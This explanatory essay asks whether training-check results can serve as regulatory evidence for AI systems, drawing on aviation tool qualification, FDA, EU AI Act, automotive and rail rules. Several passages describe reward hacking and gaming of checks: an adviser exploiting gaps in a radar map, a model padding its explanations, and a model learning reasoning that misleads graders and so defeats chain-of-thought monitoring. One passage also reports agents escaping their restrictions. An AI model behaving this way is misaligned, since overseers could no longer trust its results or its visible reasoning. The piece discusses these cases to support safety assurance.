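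## Whether a training check can count towards regulatory approval

A company might train a system until it passes an exact check almost every time, then ask the regulator to count those passes as evidence for approval. Training may have produced millions of them without any extra testing. But training a system on a check can make a pass less informative, and how much less depends mainly on whether the check covers every case or only a sample.

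### What a pass still shows after training

Engineers know this problem from reused test sets. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of an image classifier, each with a true error rate of 2%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 images. Each version gets 20 images wrong on average, but if their scores vary independently, the best will typically get only about 12 wrong. If the team submits that version with a claimed error rate of 1.2%, it will mislead the regulator, because the version would probably get about 20 wrong on 1,000 new images.

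Reinforcement learning selects far more intensively, because every training step makes outputs that passed the check more likely. For example, an AI adviser that suggests routes around storms to airline pilots might be trained on 10,000 simulated flights until it passes on all of them. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 trials without a failure would put the failure rate at no more than 0.03%, but the rule applies only if the trials did not influence the system. An adviser that had memorised a safe route for each flight would also pass all 10,000, and it might fail on a new one.

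Defenders of exact checks can reply that none of this matters if the check covers every case. If the dose calculator gives the right dose for all 1.5 million possible inputs, it doesn't matter whether it learned the formula or memorised the answers, because there is no other input on which it could go wrong. The same holds for a sound proof. The spacecraft controller that was proved safe had been trained on counterexamples found by the verifier, and this does not weaken the final proof.

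The reply is right, but the company has to run the check again after the last change to the weights. A proof also does not remove the gap between what the specification says and what it was meant to require, and training may push a system to exploit that gap. For example, one model learned to pad its explanations of access decisions.

| Check | What a pass by the finished system shows | What it leaves open |
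|---|---|---|
| Sound proof about the system | The property holds for every input in the stated set | Whether the property and its assumptions are right |
| Test of every possible input | The property holds for every input | Whether the property is right |
| Proof check or policy gate on each output in use | That output meets the rule | Whether the rule is right |
| Unit tests, answer keys or simulated scenarios from training | The system passes those cases | What it does in any other case |
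| New cases marked by the same program | Roughly how often it would pass similar cases | Mistakes the program makes every time |
| Learned judge used in training | The judge approved the output | Whether the output is good |

Most companies would probably offer new cases marked by the same program. These cases solve the problem of memorised flights, and the 3/n rule applies again. But they would miss any mistake in the program that the adviser had learned to exploit, so the regulator also needs a check that works differently.

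### When a tool needs qualification

Aviation regulators already have rules for when engineers may use the output of a development or verification tool without an independent check. They require tool qualification, which means showing that the tool is reliable enough for this. The objectives are in the standard DO-330, which the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) recognises alongside DO-178C. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* is harmonised with the FAA document as far as practicable. LDRA, a company that sells testing tools, says in its briefing *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* that a qualified tool should give at least as much confidence as the work it replaces.

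The Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS), a user group for these standards, sets out when a tool needs qualification. Its paper is educational and has no official force. The rules in FAS's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) are:

1. A tool needs no qualification if the company does not use it to show that it has met an objective.
2. A tool that could put an error into the software needs none if someone verifies its output independently.
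3. A tool that could only miss an error needs none if someone verifies its output independently and also confirms the work that it replaced.
4. In all other cases the tool needs qualification.

A compiler, which turns source code into a program the computer can run, could easily put errors into aircraft software. Yet companies normally don't qualify it, because they test the program it produces.

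If a tool does need qualification, the effort depends on what it could do wrong and on the software's design assurance level. DO-178C has five tool qualification levels (TQLs), which Rapita Systems, another maker of testing tools, sets out in a table like this:

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
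| Miss an error, where the company also uses it to justify skipping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 has 76 objectives and TQL-5 has 14. FAS explains that at TQL-5 the company treats the tool as a black box and needs no records of its development.

EASA took a similar position on AI-based tools in the discussion paper it gave Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026, which is not a rule. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If an organisation relies on an output in safety-related work without such verification, EASA thinks the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The paper covers tools that are themselves AI, so it applies more directly to a learned judge than to an exact check, which is ordinary software. A learned judge would be much harder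 to qualify than an exact check, because nobody can write down in full what it should do.

### Applying the rules to a reward checker

Suppose the route adviser is at level C. During training, a program rewards a route if it stays at least 20 nautical miles from every storm on the radar map and leaves enough fuel to land. (EASA does not yet accept systems trained this way, and the rules do not mention rewards, so some of these steps are interpretation.)

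1. Does the company claim credit for the checker? If it uses the checker only in training and has other evidence that the finished adviser is safe, the checker needs no qualification.
2. Could the checker put an error into the adviser? The rewards do not become part of the aircraft's software, but they shape the weights, which do. A cautious regulator would therefore treat the checker and the rest of the training software as tools that could insert an error, which means TQL-3 at level C.
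3. Does anyone verify the trained adviser independently? If so, the company can treat its training software like a compiler and leave it unqualified. But verifying a neural network fully is much harder than verifying a compiler's output, since traceability and structural coverage no longer help.
4. Does the company use the checker again in the final tests? Suppose it runs the adviser on 300,000 new simulated flights and submits the verdicts. Nobody is going to recheck 300,000 routes by hand, so the company is relying on the checker. As a tool that could miss an error, it would need qualification at TQL-5.
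5. Could the same mistake affect both uses? Suppose the radar map has gaps and the checker treats a gap as clear sky. The adviser then earns rewards for flying through gaps, and the final tests pass those routes as well.

Qualification might not catch the mistake in step 5, because it shows that the checker meets its requirements, and the requirement here covers only storms on the map. To catch the mistake, the company would need a second source of weather data, or a checker written by people who had not worked on the first one. The TQL-5 rating also looks too low for a checker that has supplied the rewards, since the table reserves that level for tools that cannot put errors into the software.

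The company could make better use of the same rule by installing the checker on the aircraft and having it examine every route before the pilot sees it. The checker would then be part of the aircraft's software, so DO-178C would apply to it directly. The standard suits a short program with clear requirements, like this one, but the company would still have to deal with the gaps in the map.

Engineers build and test a checker with other tools, which may also need qualification. According to a separate FAS paper, such tools need it only if the tool they help build or test is at TQL-1 to TQL-4 and nobody verifies their output. The tools used to build and test a TQL-5 checker therefore don't need qualification.

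DO-330 also has an entry on using a qualified tool to verify the outputs of an unqualified one, which is how a proof certificate would work. A company could qualify only the small program that checks the certificates and leave the large neural-network verifier that produces them unqualified, even if it has bugs. Few verifiers produce certificates yet, so this is mostly a reason to build ones that do.

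### Evidence about training or about the model

EASA and the draft joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, put most weight on how a company produced its model. In its September paper, EASA told other regulators that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process". The FAA cares more about the finished model, and has described six properties that it expects companies to turn into requirements and then demonstrate on the deployed system. Bezzecchi and colleagues list them, and for the route adviser they might mean:

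| Property | What it describes | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected ones in the data | Compare its routes with those of a slower, exact program |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its operational design domain | Test it in ordinary storms, then in weather it was not designed for |
| Expected error | How large its errors are likely to be in use | Measure how often it goes too close to a storm on new flights |
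| Confidence | How certain the measurements are | Give a 95% limit for that share |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | Move a storm by a mile and compare the routes |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Check for flights in every region and season |

Under EASA's approach, the reward itself is subject to review. An exact reward is easier to review because an assessor can read the rule about 20 nautical miles and ask what happens when the radar fails. But a high training score does little to help the company get approval. To use the score as evidence, the company would have to qualify its training tools, and EASA would prefer it to rely on those tools as little as possible.

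Under the FAA's approach, the company might not need to mention the reward. An exact check counts if it measures one of the six properties in the deployed model. For example, a proof that moving any storm by a mile never shifts the route by more than five miles would be excellent evidence about sensitivity. An adviser trained by reinforcement learning could also meet the FAA's condition that models stay fixed after training. The first property applies less well to such an adviser, because reinforcement learning usually has no list of expected outputs.

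The two positions overlap, since EASA also asks for performance on independent data and the FAA's last property is about data. Still, a company may have to prepare two sets of evidence, which Bezzecchi and colleagues think could make some products too expensive to develop. They suggest that the two agencies use their existing safety agreement to accept each other's findings on AI.

For a system trained on exact rewards, the FAA's measurements seem the more important evidence, because only they concern the model that will fly. But an assessor can't choose good measurements without knowing how the system was trained. If the company tests for distance from storms on the same radar map that the reward used, the results will look excellent. The assessor has to know what the reward was to see that the test needs different weather data.

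### Medical devices and the EU AI Act

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already lets companies release some retrained models if the models satisfy a fixed rule. The maker of a medical device normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan with the original device. The plan describes the changes the company intends, how it will make and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If a later change follows the plan, the company can release it without another application.

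For example, a company might plan to retrain a program that detects collapsed lungs whenever hospitals buy new scanners. The plan could allow release only if the new version finds at least 92% of the collapsed lungs in a sealed set of 2,000 X-rays and keeps false alarms within a stated limit. A computer can apply that rule exactly. The FDA approves the rule, the data and the permitted changes beforehand, so the company can't adjust them later to let a disappointing model pass.

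Such a rule works only while the sealed X-rays stay out of training. In 2021 the FDA and British and Canadian regulators published guiding principles on machine learning that call for independent training and test sets. The principles also mention less obvious links between the sets, such as images of the same patient in both. Using the sealed X-rays to choose among retrained versions of the model would also weaken the rule.

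The EU's AI Act places similar duties on providers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Providers must ensure appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, state the accuracy in the instructions, and test against metrics and thresholds they set in advance. Before sale, each system goes through a conformity assessment, which the provider carries out alone or with an outside body, depending on the product. If a system continues to learn, changes the provider specified at the first assessment do not require a new one, much as under the FDA's plans.

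The Act requires the technical documentation to explain what the system is designed to optimise for, so an assessor should be able to compare the training reward with the final tests. But the Act does not treat the reward as proof of accuracy. Amendments that the European Parliament approved in June 2026 move the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, such as those for employment or border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products, according to Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026).

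### Cars and trains

Some driving regulations contain rules exact enough to serve as rewards. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. In its original version of 2020, the car must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in front of it if the time to collision is more than

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed. The other vehicle's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. At a difference of 10 m/s the limit is 1.18 seconds, so the car must avoid the collision if the gap is more than 11.8 metres.

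A developer could train a car on this rule in a simulator. But if the reward covered only what the rule requires, the car would not be rewarded for braking at a gap of 11 metres, even though braking could make the crash less severe. The regulation also lets the testing body choose the exact speeds and positions in the official tests, which makes it harder to train for those tests alone.

The training simulator would not automatically count as evidence either. Under the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, a manufacturer that relies on simulation must show that the simulation is credible, partly by comparing it with physical tests. The authorities also examine the company's safety management and conduct their own tests. In the United States, carmakers mostly certify their own vehicles against federal standards. UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, calls for a structured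 safety argument and an independent assessment of it, but sets no pass mark for any particular test. A company could include training results in that argument if it explained why they were relevant.

Rail standards classify tools much as aviation standards do. EN 50128, the long-standing European standard for railway software, has one class for tools that could fail to reveal a fault and another for tools whose output could end up in the running program. A reward checker would again fall between the two. Sectors outside aviation face no technical obstacle to using DO-330, since AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* explains that each sector can define its own criteria and then apply the standard's objectives.

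Railways have also long accepted proofs. For the driverless line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998, developers proved that the safety software met its specification and did not run unit tests on it. This is a good precedent for counting a sound proof in place of tests. However, the developers wrote that software so that it could be proved correct, and no railway has comparable proofs for a large neural network.

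### Safety cases for frontier training

OpenAI has proposed applying some of this discipline to training itself. On 28 September 2026, after several incidents in which its agents had escaped their restrictions, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

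The proposal includes an example of keeping a training check separate from a safety check. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the automated graders that set rewards should not see this reasoning. If they did, a model might learn to write reasoning that earns a good grade and stop revealing what it is about to do. The reasoning would then be much less useful for monitoring, just as sealed X-rays stop being useful once a model has trained on them.

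OpenAI also wants developers to repair training tasks that reward cheating, and to track whether models recognise that they are being tested. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a second team member would write a report looking for holes in the safety case. Each senior reviewer could then veto the run, and auditors would have enough access to check the claims. These are sensible precautions, but the reviewers with a veto all work for OpenAI. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so following them would not show whether a model was safe to release.

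By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi is unsure that the September proposal would be enough, but considers it far better than current practice if OpenAI fully carries it out. The same post reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, which could eventually give outsiders a common basis for judging safety cases.

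OpenAI's leaders have since suggested that companies should have to show adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set capability threshold. They left open who would enforce this, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A program can compute perplexity exactly, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, and InfoCom notes that nobody outside the company can verify them.
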